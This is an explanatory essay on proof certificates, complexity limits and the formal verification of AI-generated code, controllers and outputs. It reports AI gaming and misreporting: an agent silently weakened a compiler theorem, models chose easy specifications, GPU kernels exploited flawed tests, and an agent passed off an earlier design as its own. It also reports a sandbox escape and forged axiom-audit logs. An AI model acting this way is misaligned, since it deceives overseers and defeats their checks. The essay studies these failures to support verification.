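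Thomas and his co-writer, Max, have bet $256 on whether such defences will hold. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-written proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is flawed, and experienced Lean programmers who examine it need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. Max expects this because AI companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean proofs, and models trained to pass a test often learn to cheat. He also points out that outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's models found Lean's faults on request or while cheating in training.

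Thomas expects more faults too, but he thinks people will find them quickly. The exported proof is plain data, so programmers can safely inspect it in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel is likely to cause trouble elsewhere. For example, the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof produces an error before it reaches the kernel if it is written as ordinary Lean source. He worries more about a small trick hidden among millions of lines, and admits he gave little attention to misleading theorem statements.

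## Which claims have short certificates

The refutation for Schur number five takes up two petabytes, though a better proof format might shrink it. Complexity theory deals with which kinds of claim always have short certificates in some format and which probably don't have them in any format.

A certificate counts as short if its length is at most polynomial in the length of the claim, for example at most n³ symbols for a claim of n symbols. A kind of claim belongs to the class NP if every true claim of that kind has a short certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time. "This formula has a solution" is in NP, because the solution is the certificate. A kind of claim belongs to coNP if its denials are in NP. "This formula has no solution" is in coNP, because if the claim is false, a solution disproves it.

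Few researchers expect "this formula has no solution" to be in NP as well, because NP and coNP would then be equal. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed how to translate every claim in NP into the claim that a corresponding formula has a solution. The same translation turns every claim in coNP into the claim that a formula has no solution. If every formula without a solution had a short refutation, every true claim in coNP would therefore have a short certificate, including claims that no timetable meets a school's requirements or that no delivery route is shorter than 1,000 km.

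Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ. Such a proof would also show that P, the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, differs from NP. Reversing an algorithm's answer to a question answers the opposite question, so if P equalled NP, coNP would equal NP too.

### Pratt's certificates for primes

Some kinds of claim have short certificates whether they are true or false. In a linear programming maximization problem, a feasible point shows that the optimum is at least some value, and dual multipliers show that it is no larger. Primality is a less obvious example. A pair of factors certifies that a number is composite, and in 1975 Vaughan Pratt found short certificates that a number is prime.

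His certificate for a prime n consists of a number a and the prime factors of n − 1. The checker works with remainders after division by n and confirms that:

- aⁿ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1
- for each prime factor q of n − 1, a raised to the power (n − 1)/q leaves a different remainder

This is the full certificate for 23. The checker accepts 2 as prime without proof.

| n | Factors of n − 1 | a | First test | Second test |
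|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 · 11 | 5 | 5²² → 1 | 5¹¹ → 22, 5² → 2 |
| 11 | 2 · 5 | 2 | 2¹⁰ → 1 | 2⁵ → 10, 2² → 4 |
| 5 | 2 · 2 | 2 | 2⁴ → 1 | 2² → 4 |

The remainders of 5, 5², 5³ and so on, on division by 23, repeat in a cycle. Since 5²² leaves 1, the length of the cycle divides 22. The second test rules out lengths 1, 2 and 11, so the cycle has 22 different remainders. None of them shares a factor greater than 1 with 23, because multiplying by 5 often enough turns each of them into 1. The cycle therefore contains every number from 1 to 22, so none of the numbers from 2 to 22 divides 23, and 23 is prime.

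Without the last two rows, a producer could pass off a composite factor as prime. For example, a checker that accepted 20 as prime would also accept a = 20 as proof that 21 is prime. The certificate stays short even with the extra rows. The odd prime factors of n − 1 multiply to at most half of n, so the table has fewer rows than n has binary digits. For a prime with 600 decimal digits, that is fewer than 2,000 rows.

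### A theorem about every proof system

In the 1970s, Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether there is a proof system with a short proof for every tautology, meaning every formula that is true under all assignments. A formula has no solution exactly when its negation is a tautology, so a proof of the negation shows that the formula has no solution.

*The Cook-Reckhow definition* (Krajíček, 2019) describes how Cook and Reckhow defined a proof system as any function f that is computable in polynomial time and whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. A string w is a proof of the formula A if f(w) = A. Such a function amounts to a fast checker that is sound and complete. The definition doesn't limit the length of proofs, so even a table of all 2ⁿ assignments to a formula's n variables counts as a proof. The definition covers resolution, calculations with polynomials or linear inequalities, and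 proofs in a mathematical theory that a formula is a tautology.

They proved that a proof system with short proofs of every tautology exists if and only if NP = coNP. Such a system's proofs would be short certificates for tautologies, and therefore for every claim in coNP, since each can be translated into a claim that some formula is a tautology. Conversely, if NP = coNP, tautologies have short certificates, and the checker for those certificates is itself a proof system.

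So if NP and coNP differ, no future format can give every formula a short proof. For any given polynomial, DRAT, VeriPB and Lean would each have infinitely many true claims whose shortest proofs exceed that bound. Krajíček reports that most researchers think NP and coNP likely differ. They are far from proving it. Nobody has even ruled out that ordinary textbook logic has short proofs of every tautology.

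### Pigeons and holes

Weaker systems have known limits. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes if each hole holds at most one. Let pᵢⱼ be true if pigeon i is in hole j. For three pigeons and two holes, the formula has a clause for each pigeon, such as "p₁₁ or p₁₂", and a clause for each pair of pigeons and each hole, such as "not p₁₁ or not p₂₁".

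Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution derives one clause at a time and has no rule for counting.

Cutting planes can count. Each pair of pigeons gives an inequality for hole 1:

- p₁₁ + p₂₁ ≤ 1
- p₁₁ + p₃₁ ≤ 1
- p₂₁ + p₃₁ ≤ 1

Adding them gives 2(p₁₁ + p₂₁ + p₃₁) ≤ 3, and halving and rounding down gives p₁₁ + p₂₁ + p₃₁ ≤ 1. The same is true for hole 2, so at most two of the six variables are 1. But each pigeon needs a hole, so at least three are 1, a contradiction.

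With more pigeons, the proof adds them one at a time. Suppose it has shown that the sum S of the variables for the first k pigeons in a hole is at most 1, and let p be the variable for the next pigeon. Adding k − 1 copies of S ≤ 1 to the k inequalities that pair p with an earlier pigeon's variable gives kS + kp ≤ 2k − 1. Dividing by k and rounding the right side down gives S + p ≤ 1. The whole refutation takes on the order of n³ steps.

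The length of a refutation also depends on how large the numbers in the inequalities can be. *Further simulations between tropical and linear programming* (2026) studies a related system and limits the right-hand side of its inequalities, which is roughly how many terms must be true. Short refutations exist when the limit is about 2n, but refutations are again exponentially long when it is below a small multiple of n/log n.

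Pavel Pudlák showed in 1997 that cutting planes has hard formulas of its own. A richer proof language changes which formulas are hard, but by Cook and Reckhow's theorem, probably no language makes them all easy.

### Short certificates that nobody can find

Resolution also has short refutations of the pigeonhole formulas if the proof may introduce new variables as abbreviations, as DRAT allows. The proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon sits in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon has left. A new variable qᵢⱼ stands for "pigeon i is in hole j after this change". Repeating the step leads to two pigeons in one hole.

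An ordinary clause-learning solver does not introduce such variables. Every clause it learns follows by resolution, so it needs exponential time on these formulas even though DRAT can express a short proof. A scheme can therefore be complete, with a short certificate for every true claim, even when the producer has no practical way to find those certificates.

The claim "this number has no prime factor below k" always has a short certificate, which lists all the number's prime factors with a Pratt certificate for each. But the producer would have to factor the number, which is infeasible for the 600-digit examples mentioned at the start. Pratt's own scheme has the same difficulty, because to certify that n is prime, the producer has to factor n − 1.

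Finding the shortest proof in a fixed system is also hard. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that if an algorithm can find a resolution refutation in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one, then P = NP. Others soon proved the same for cutting planes.

### Questions and random numbers

A checker can verify more claims if it can ask the producer questions and make random choices. In an interactive proof, a producer can always convince the checker of a true claim, but even the most powerful producer has only a small probability of convincing it of a false one.

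Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to prove how many solutions a formula has, called the sum-check protocol. It first turns logic into arithmetic. For example, a + b − ab is 1 if "a or b" is true and 0 if it is false. Adding up this expression over all four assignments gives 3, the number of solutions. The expression also has a value when a and b are other numbers, and the protocol depends on this. To verify the total of 3 with arithmetic modulo 101:

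1. The producer adds up the expression for b = 0 and b = 1, leaves a open, and sends the result, a + 1. The checker confirms that its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 3.
2. The checker picks a random value for a, say 5. The producer now has to show that the remaining sum is 5 + 1 = 6. It sends 5 − 4b, whose values at b = 0 and b = 1 are 5 and 1.
3. The checker picks a random value for b, say 7, and gets 5 − 28 = −23. The original expression also gives 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so the checker accepts.

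Suppose the producer claims four solutions instead. In the first step it must send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2a + 1. This line meets the true one, a + 1, only at a = 0. If the checker picks any other number, the producer must then prove another false claim. With a = 5, for example, that claim is that the remaining sum is 11. The chance that a false claim escapes detection is at most 1 in 101 per round, and practical systems reduce it by using much larger primes.

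For n variables, the protocol replaces a sum of 2ⁿ terms with n short rounds. A producer can prove that a formula has no solution by proving that the number of solutions is 0 modulo a prime above 2ⁿ, since no other possible count is congruent to 0. The checker needs only polynomial time, though the producer may need exponential time. Unlike a refutation, a record of the exchange is not proof to anyone else, because a producer who knew the random numbers in advance could have forged it.

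Adi Shamir extended the method in 1990 to everything in PSPACE, which includes the claim that a planning task has no plan. Interactive proofs can't go beyond PSPACE, because polynomial memory is enough to compute the producer's best strategy. Computer scientists write this result as IP = PSPACE.

### Succinct arguments

Randomness also lets a checker read very little of a written proof. By the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992, every true claim in NP has a certificate of polynomial length that a checker can test by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. The checker always accepts a correct certificate, and it rejects any certificate for a false claim at least half the time. Repeating the test makes accepting a false claim as unlikely as the user wants.

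Such certificates spread every mistake over the whole text. For instance, a polynomial of degree 10 has 11 coefficients, and a spot check can easily miss a change to one of them. The producer can instead write down the polynomial's values modulo 101 at all 101 points. Two different polynomials agree on at most 10 of these points, so checking one point at random reveals the difference about nine times in ten.

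The certificate itself is still long, and a producer who kept it and answered queries about it could make up the answers along the way. In Joe Kilian's solution, also from 1992, the producer first commits to the certificate with a Merkle tree, hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single short value is left. After sending this value, the producer can reveal any one of a million entries along with about 20 hashes that tie it to the commitment. Silvio Micali then removed the need for interaction by using a hash function to compute the checker's random choices from the commitment, which produces a short certificate that anyone can check.

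Succinct arguments are called arguments because they are weaker than proofs. A false claim can have a certificate that the checker accepts, but finding one should take an infeasible amount of computation. The trusted computing base therefore includes a cryptographic assumption. In return, some versions are zero-knowledge, which means the certificate reveals nothing about private data such as a model's weights.

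### Proving which model ran

A company that sells access to a language model could secretly run a smaller one instead. It can use a succinct argument to prove that a given output came from the model it committed to. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the systems that do this. Most of the systems for large models use sum-check for matrix products, whose entries are sums, and tables of permitted values for other functions.

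Several groups have measured the resources this requires. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a compiler for many kinds of network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) includes measurements of zkLLM, an earlier system that runs on graphics processors. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole generated answer at once, and *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also covers an agent's calls to outside tools. Most of them test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The hardware differs, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

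| System | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch | GPT-2 | 599 s | 12 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 0.34 s per token | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 0.70 s per token | 1–3.7 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.40 s per token | 0.42 s |

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one is still far too slow for everyday use with large models. Xia and colleagues put the work of proving one step of fine-tuning at about a thousand times the original computation. The proof has to account for every intermediate value, in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips weren't built for. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, which would be a huge improvement. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that, as of 12 August, outsiders had no way to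 rerun the test and Attestable hadn't said which proof system it used.

Checking only a sample of the computation takes less time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to all 47 pieces of a run of the model TinyLlama, then proves the first, the last and five random ones. This took 277 seconds, instead of 1,256 for all 47. However, if a dishonest provider altered just one of the other 45 pieces, the five random samples would include it only one time in nine.

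Even a complete proof shows only which computation ran. If a model answers that the prime 8,053 is composite, the proof confirms that the model gave that answer. It may not even show that a large model produced the answer. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which the provider keeps the advertised architecture and parameter count but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof still passes, so the user also needs to know that the committed weights are the right ones.

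### Claims about runs of any length

All the claims so far are about finite objects, so a computer could in principle settle them by trying every possibility. Claims about programs that may run forever are harder. If a program halts, the record of its run certifies that it does. Some programs that never halt are also easy to certify, such as one that returns to an earlier state. But no scheme has a certificate for every program that never halts, however long the certificates may be.

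If every program that never halts had a checkable certificate of that fact, one could decide whether any program halts by running it while testing every possible certificate in turn. Eventually, either the program would halt or a valid certificate would be found. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

Rice's theorem extends the limit to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or none do. For example, no algorithm can decide whether a program ever returns 7. An input on which the program returns 7 is a certificate that it does. There can't also be a complete certificate scheme for the claim that a program never returns 7, because the same double search would then decide the question.

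Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, ask whether a sufficiently good AI model could get around this. They consider a producer that proposes certificates and a checker that tests them, up to some limit on the number of attempts. When the checker accepts a certificate, the answer "yes" is correct. But if the question is undecidable, the pair gives up on infinitely many claims that do have a certificate. If it gave up on only finitely many, a programmer could correct those with a lookup table, and the result would be an algorithm for an undecidable question.

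The argument requires only that the producer be a computer program, so it covers even a model trained on every proof ever written. A better model finds more certificates within the limit, but its failure to find one still does not prove that none exists. Kang and Kim apply this to the sandbox from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 before attacking the company Hugging Face. An escape is a finite certificate that a sandbox is unsafe, but passing any number of tests does not certify that it is safe.

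Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them. Kang and Kim reply that a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, far too many to check one by one. In practice, a safety proof still has to cover all the states together, for example with an inductive invariant.

Undecidability limits methods that must work for every program, but nobody needs to certify every program. Kang and Kim accept this, and recommend designing a system so that it has a safety proof before deployment. For any given theory, there are safe programs it can't prove safe. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in Lean's logic and halts if it finds one. If the logic is consistent, the program runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem Lean can't prove that. Practical programs are rarely like this, because the people who write them usually have a reason to think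 they work, and a proof can start from that reason.

A programmer can also change a program to make the proof easier. The loop behind the Collatz conjecture halves n if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. Nobody knows whether it stops for every starting number. If the programmer adds a counter that ends the loop after a million passes, the number of passes left is a ranking function, and a checker can confirm at once that the loop terminates. The specification then has to allow the answer "not settled within a million passes".

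## AI-written code and designs that come with proofs

A language model that writes a program together with its proof can choose a program that is easy to prove. The usual workflow has four steps:

1. A person writes the specification.
2. The model writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The checker accepts the proof or returns errors.
4. If there are errors, the model tries again, up to some limit.

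Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers, a and b. The specification requires a result that is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. The model might write "if a > b, return a, otherwise return b". The proof then has two cases. In the first, a > b and the result is a, which is at least a, at least b, and equal to a.

In Lean and Rocq, the model has to write the proof steps itself. Dafny and Verus, which are built for program verification, compute verification conditions and send them to an SMT solver, so the model needs to supply only hints, such as loop invariants. However, the user normally has to trust the solver.

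### Benchmarks for verified code

Three benchmarks from 2025 measure how often models can write code with valid proofs. Verina tests whether a model can write code, a specification and a proof in Lean. CLEVER has 161 short problems, also in Lean, for which the model must write a specification that provably matches one written by people, then a program with a proof. The vericoding benchmark supplies more than 12,000 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and the model writes the program and the proof.

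Two studies start from existing code. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoRocq, an agent that proves lemmas about C programs from SV-COMP. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) uses a model to translate Python functions into the language of the verification tool Why3 and add specifications.

| Test | Checker | Model | What it writes | Success |
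|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | Lean | best of those tested | code, specification, proof | 4.9% of proofs |
| CLEVER | Lean | best of those tested | specification, code, proofs | 1 of 161 |
| Vericoding | Dafny | off-the-shelf models | code, proof | 82% |
| Vericoding | Verus | off-the-shelf models | code, proof | 44% |
| Vericoding | Lean | off-the-shelf models | code, proof | 27% |
| Tu and colleagues | Rocq | AutoRocq | proof | 30.9% of lemmas |
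| Danial and Khan | Why3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | translation, specification | 9 of 10 |

Dafny's high rate is partly due to its solver, which fills in most of the proof steps, though the three languages also have different sets of problems. Unlike Vericoding, Verina and CLEVER test whether a model can turn a vague request into a specification, but their programs are short.

The Verina figure is for one attempt without feedback from the checker, so it understates what an agent can do. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, AutoRocq tried 59 proof steps, 48 of which failed, and still finished the proof in under three minutes. Stérin's test of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that models have also improved since 2025.

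Danial and Khan's result is less impressive than it looks. They tested only ten functions, and no proof connects the translated program to the Python code that the user runs. For a function that adds up an array, the model needed all ten permitted attempts, and in the last one it replaced the loop with a simpler recursive function. Danial and Khan also found that when a detailed requirement was hard to prove, the model used the simplest specification instead.

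### A compiler pass proved with Claude Code

In February 2026, Zoe Paraskevopoulou tested an AI agent on a much longer proof, described in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, had to prove in Rocq that one pass of the compiler CertiCoq is correct. The pass names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let a = g(x), let r = f(a), return r". The theorem is that if the original program finishes with some value, the compiled program finishes with a matching one.

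She and a colleague had already spent several months proving a related pass correct. At first she asked the agent to complete an abandoned 1,200-line attempt at the new proof, but it got stuck. She then had it start again with the finished proof of the related pass as a template. The new proof took about 96 hours and has 7,783 lines, though she puts the length at about 6,000 in parts of her paper. She explained some of the reasoning in plain language and corrected two commands near the end by hand.

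The time saved is hard to measure because she didn't record her own hours, and because the earlier proof required inventing a technique that the agent could reuse. The earlier proof is 5,294 lines long, about a third shorter than the agent's.

The agent also weakened a theorem without telling her. A compiler shouldn't turn a program that runs forever into one that stops. The earlier proof rules this out by showing that if the original program is still running after n steps, the compiled one is still running after at least n steps. This fails for the new pass because compiled programs can take fewer steps. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original and two in the compiled version.

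The agent removed the requirement "at least n" and filled in 0 for the number of steps. Every program is still running after zero steps, so this part of the theorem became true of any compiler, including one that makes endless programs stop. Rocq accepted the change, which was noticed only when the proof of the final theorem required the missing bound. The agent then found a counterexample to the original claim but could not repair the argument, so the finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

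### GPU programs with proofs of equivalence

AI agents also write programs for graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of threads at once. Developers usually test these programs on sample inputs, and some AI-written programs have shown fake speedups by exploiting flaws in the tests. In one case, excluding the affected tasks cut the reported average speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) have agents prove in Lean that a GPU program computes the same function as a reference written in PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. One of their examples multiplies two matrices in slabs. The threads copy a slab of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the two slabs, and then copy the next pair. Before the threads copy again, the program needs a barrier, an instruction that makes every thread wait for the others. Without it, a fast thread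 could overwrite a number that a slower one hasn't read yet, but the program might still pass every test because the threads may always finish in the right order on a particular GPU.

LARK works in three stages:

1. It proves that there are no data races. Between two barriers, no thread may write to a place that another thread reads or writes.
2. An agent rearranges the program's instructions into loops and proves that the new version does the same thing.
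3. An agent proves that the new version matches the reference.

The first stage lets the later proofs treat the threads as if they ran one after another, instead of having to cover every order in which thousands of threads could run. The second stage makes proofs by induction possible. When Zhang and colleagues skipped it for one complicated program, the agent used 29% more input tokens because it kept re-proving the same loop body.

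They tested LARK on twelve single operations and five combined ones, all written by AI in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs:

| Model writing the proofs | Programs | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | single | 10 of 12 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | single | 7 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | single | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | single | 3 of 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | combined | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | combined | 5 of 5 |

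The proofs are expensive. GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million input tokens for each single operation it proved.

LARK also verified nine of ten programs from widely used open-source projects. It rejected the tenth because one thread reads a value while another may be writing it. The program never uses that value, so the race is harmless and no test would reveal it. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt all ten programs first, so the theorems are about the adapted versions. In nine programs the changes affected the meaning, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

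Agents write most of the proofs, but they don't write the theorem. Fixed definitions generate it from the task's list of inputs and outputs, so an agent can't weaken it as Claude did in the compiler proof. The user still has to trust several things besides Lean:

- the Lean model of the GPU, whose operations Zhang and colleagues compared with real hardware on random inputs
- a standard result about race-free programs, which they use without a Lean proof
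- the Lean version of the PyTorch reference

An agent writes the Lean version of the reference, and no proof shows that it matches the original. If the Lean version left out a scaling factor, LARK would accept a GPU program with the same omission. The agent writes the Lean version without seeing the GPU program, and Zhang and colleagues test it against the original. These precautions make a shared mistake less likely but don't rule it out.

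The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, while real GPUs round. In 16-bit floating point, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2,048 unchanged, but adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. LARK treats the two orders as equivalent and leaves rounding to tests. Its model assumes unlimited memory, so the proof doesn't rule out writes beyond the space the program was given.

### Control laws with certificates

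Designs for physical systems can come with certificates too. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado et al., 2026), language models propose spacecraft controllers, which compute thrust from the current position and speed. Each proposal includes a Lyapunov function, which plays a similar role to a ranking function. It assigns a number to every state, and that number must fall by a fixed proportion at each step.

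Suppose a controller halves a spacecraft's distance x to the docking port at every step. The function x² then falls to a quarter of its value each time. If the spacecraft starts 10 metres away, x² drops from 100 to below 0.01 in seven steps, which proves that the spacecraft is within 10 centimetres of the port.

The checker uses exact fractions to test such conditions in the docking and spacecraft-pursuit problems. A fixed template then turns the best certificates into Lean proofs, so no model has to write them. This helps because models struggled with these proofs. In a separate test, the open model gpt-oss failed to prove any of 11 such statements in 88 calls.

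Certificates were much easier to find when the search took them into account from the start. In one docking experiment, the search kept certified designs as starting points for new ones, and 515 of 10,120 new proposals had valid certificates. Without this rule, none did, and a later attempt to certify the 9,399 controllers from that run succeeded for only 2.

Language models weren't essential, though. In the main docking test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol found controllers with a median guaranteed docking time of about 38 steps, compared with 52 for a standard design method. But a conventional optimizer that also adjusted the certificate reached 40 steps, and Jain and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between it and either model.

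Jain and colleagues' first audit of the Lean proofs had a serious flaw. A Lean file can introduce new axioms, including false ones, so a user has to check which axioms a proof relies on. The audit read the list of axioms from the log that Lean printed while compiling the file. But a file can also print its own text to that log, so a dishonest producer could forge the list, and the audit accepted a proof of False this way. AI agents found the flaw when the researchers had them attack the system. A separate program now gets the axioms directly from Lean, and it has to reject a test file that contains a false axiom.

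Another agent took a different shortcut. It found the best design from an earlier run in the project's files and submitted it as its own. The certificate was valid, so the design was safe to use under the stated assumptions, but the result was not evidence of the agent's ability to design controllers. Jain and colleagues excluded the run and hid the old results from later agents.

The guarantees also depend on a simplified model of motion, in which thrust changes the spacecraft's speed during a step but doesn't affect its position until the next one. All 24 docking and pursuit designs rechecked with a more accurate model kept a valid certificate. But for the six best pursuit designs, the guaranteed limit on the spacecraft's distance from its target grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7, and these designs lost their lead over the others.

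### Proving that an output follows a policy

Most programmers don't write a formal specification for every function. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) proposes proof-carrying code completions. As in the original proof-carrying code, the user chooses a general safety property once, such as "no file path may lead outside its folder". The tool adds conditions to every library function that could violate the property, and the model has to prove those conditions wherever its code calls one of these functions.

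In their only case study, GPT-4 had to add a file name to the path /home/user/documents/. Its Python version joined the two, so a file name such as ../../etc/passwd would lead out of the folder. Its Dafny version passed verification on the first attempt, but only because GPT-4 made most of the same conditions preconditions of its own function, so the caller has to prove them. If the file name comes from a user, some other part of the program still has to check it.

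Kamran and colleagues wrote the conditions by hand and left automating this to future work. They also found it far harder to get a model to write Dafny than a mainstream language.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to answers and decisions, calling it proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a formal rule, and the AI system returns its answer with a proof that the answer follows the rule. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, answer, proof and checker version in a ledger that nobody can alter later. An auditor can then confirm what the user relied on and when. The researchers built examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendation systems.

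The rules have to be decidable, and Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose. They also leave others to ensure that the inputs are genuine and the rule is right. If the tax rate is 20%, a proof can show that an income of 50,000 leads to a tax of 10,000, but not that the taxpayer earned 50,000.

A policy protects only against the actions it covers. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a preprint from the company Ascendr, describes a system that checks an agent's proposed actions against formal preconditions before carrying them out. In a small test with files, the system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions the experimenter had inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. Blocking the rest would have required extending the preconditions.

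### Specifications that ask for too little

Suppose a user specifies only that a sorting routine must return an ordered list. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The obvious repairs also leave gaps. For the input 2, 1, 1:

| Requirement | Wrong output that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is ordered | the empty list |
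| It is ordered and has the right length | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same set of values | 1, 2, 2 |
| It is ordered and contains each value as often as the input does | none |

The last version determines the output for a list of numbers. But if the routine sorts customer records by age, that version doesn't determine the order of customers who are the same age. It also doesn't limit running time or memory.

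The precondition can also be wrong. A theorem that begins "if the list has fewer than zero elements" is vacuous, meaning it is true of every program because no input satisfies the condition. Zhang and colleagues cite audits of published Lean benchmarks that found vacuous theorems, missing assumptions and problems that were easier than intended.

A specification written by the same model as the program provides weaker evidence, because one misunderstanding can affect both. If a user asks for a program that removes duplicates, the model may interpret this as removing only adjacent duplicates. It could then write that specification and prove that a program meets it, even though the program leaves the list 1, 2, 1 unchanged. The model may also write a weaker specification because that makes the proof easier. Reading the specification protects the user only if they can tell that something is missing.

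A fuller specification could have prevented one of the two faults in the lean-zip experiment, the crashes in the archive parser. The library's round-trip theorem covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, but an archive from a stranger can contain any bytes. A specification could require the parser to return either the files or an error for every input, and to use memory in proportion to the size of the archive. Ruling out the other fault, an overflow in Lean's runtime, would require a proof about the runtime's C++ code.

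### Testing a specification

The simplest way to test a specification is to try it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. For the input 2, 1, 1, a sorting specification should accept 1, 1, 2 and reject both the empty list and 1, 2, 2. Verina uses such tests to grade the specifications that models write. A few well-chosen wrong outputs can quickly expose a weak specification, but someone has to think of them.

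Mutation testing produces wrong programs automatically. The tester makes a small change to a correct program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and tries to verify the result. If the changed program gives wrong answers but still passes, the specification is too weak. Zhang and colleagues made 42 such changes to three verified GPU programs, in three languages, and LARK rejected every one.

However, 11 of the 42 failed simple checks before any proof was attempted, so they reveal little about the theorem. A rejection is also weak evidence if the agent just failed to find a proof, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of each of the other 31 rejections. Ten programs had a data race, and the analysis showed that 18 computed a different function. The last three needed an assumption that the task didn't provide.

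Kamran and colleagues check for contradictory preconditions by adding the line "assert false" to the start of a Dafny function. If no input meets the preconditions, the verifier can prove even this line. Their GPT-4 example passed the test because the verifier could not prove the assertion. But a verifier can fail to detect a contradiction, and preconditions that allow only one useless input would also pass.

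A theorem also gets tested when another proof relies on it, which is how Paraskevopoulou discovered that the agent had weakened hers. No later proof relies on the final theorem, so it needs a different check. A second person can write a specification independently, and a model can try to prove the two specifications equivalent, as CLEVER requires. If both people forgot the same requirement, the equivalence proof won't reveal the omission.

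These methods are unlikely to reveal a property that nobody thought of, such as a limit on the sorting routine's running time, but running the program can reveal some of these properties. For example, the fuzzers that tested lean-zip could look for crashes without a specification for the parser, because users almost never want a program to crash.

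## AI outputs that resist certification

Unlike a crash, a misleading summary gives no obvious sign of a fault, and neither does a drug that won't work. Outputs like these may have no cheap certificate for one or more of four reasons:

- Nobody has an agreed formal specification, as with "this summary is fair".
- The claim is about the world and depends on a model that nobody has proved correct, as with "this drug lowers blood pressure".
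- The claim covers everything a system will do in future, as with "this agent never deletes a file without permission".
- The claim is exact, but checking it would take too much work, as with "White can always avoid losing at chess".

A faster computer might one day solve chess, but no amount of computation can establish what makes a summary fair. Claims about future behavior can sometimes be certified, because an inductive invariant can cover an infinite run.

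### Summaries and policy arguments

Suppose a company's report gives sales of €200 million in 2024 and €230 million in 2025, with €25 million of the increase coming from a single order, and a model summarizes it as "Sales rose by 15%". A checker can confirm that both sales figures appear in the report and that 30 is 15% of 200, but not that leaving out the single order was fair.

Requiring every statement in a summary to follow from the report doesn't rule out a misleading summary, or even an empty one. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that even a genuine photograph can mislead if someone shows it out of context.

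In a policy argument, a checker can test the steps but not the premises. Suppose a model generates an argument that raising the tax on each packet of cigarettes by 10% would cut sales by 4% and therefore raise revenue. The checker can confirm that 1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056, so revenue would rise by 5.6% if sales fell by 4%. It can't confirm the 4% figure, which is an empirical claim. Whether the extra revenue justifies the burden on poorer smokers is a question of values that better sales data wouldn't settle.

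### Bridges, drugs and medical advice

Calculations for a bridge are easy to certify. Suppose a steel beam 10 metres long rests on supports at its ends and carries 20 kilonewtons, about the weight of two tonnes, at its middle. Ignoring the beam's own weight, the greatest bending moment is the load times the length divided by 4, or 50 kilonewton-metres. If the beam's section modulus, which measures how well its shape resists bending, is 500 cm³, the greatest stress is 100 newtons per square millimetre, below the 235 or so at which a common structural steel starts to bend permanently.

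For a whole bridge, software solves thousands of equations to find how far each part moves under load. The checker only has to substitute the answers back into the equations. But this check can't confirm that the builders used the right steel, that the ground is firm or that no heavier lorry will cross. Engineers add a safety margin to allow for such errors. In the example, the load could more than double before the steel reached its limit.

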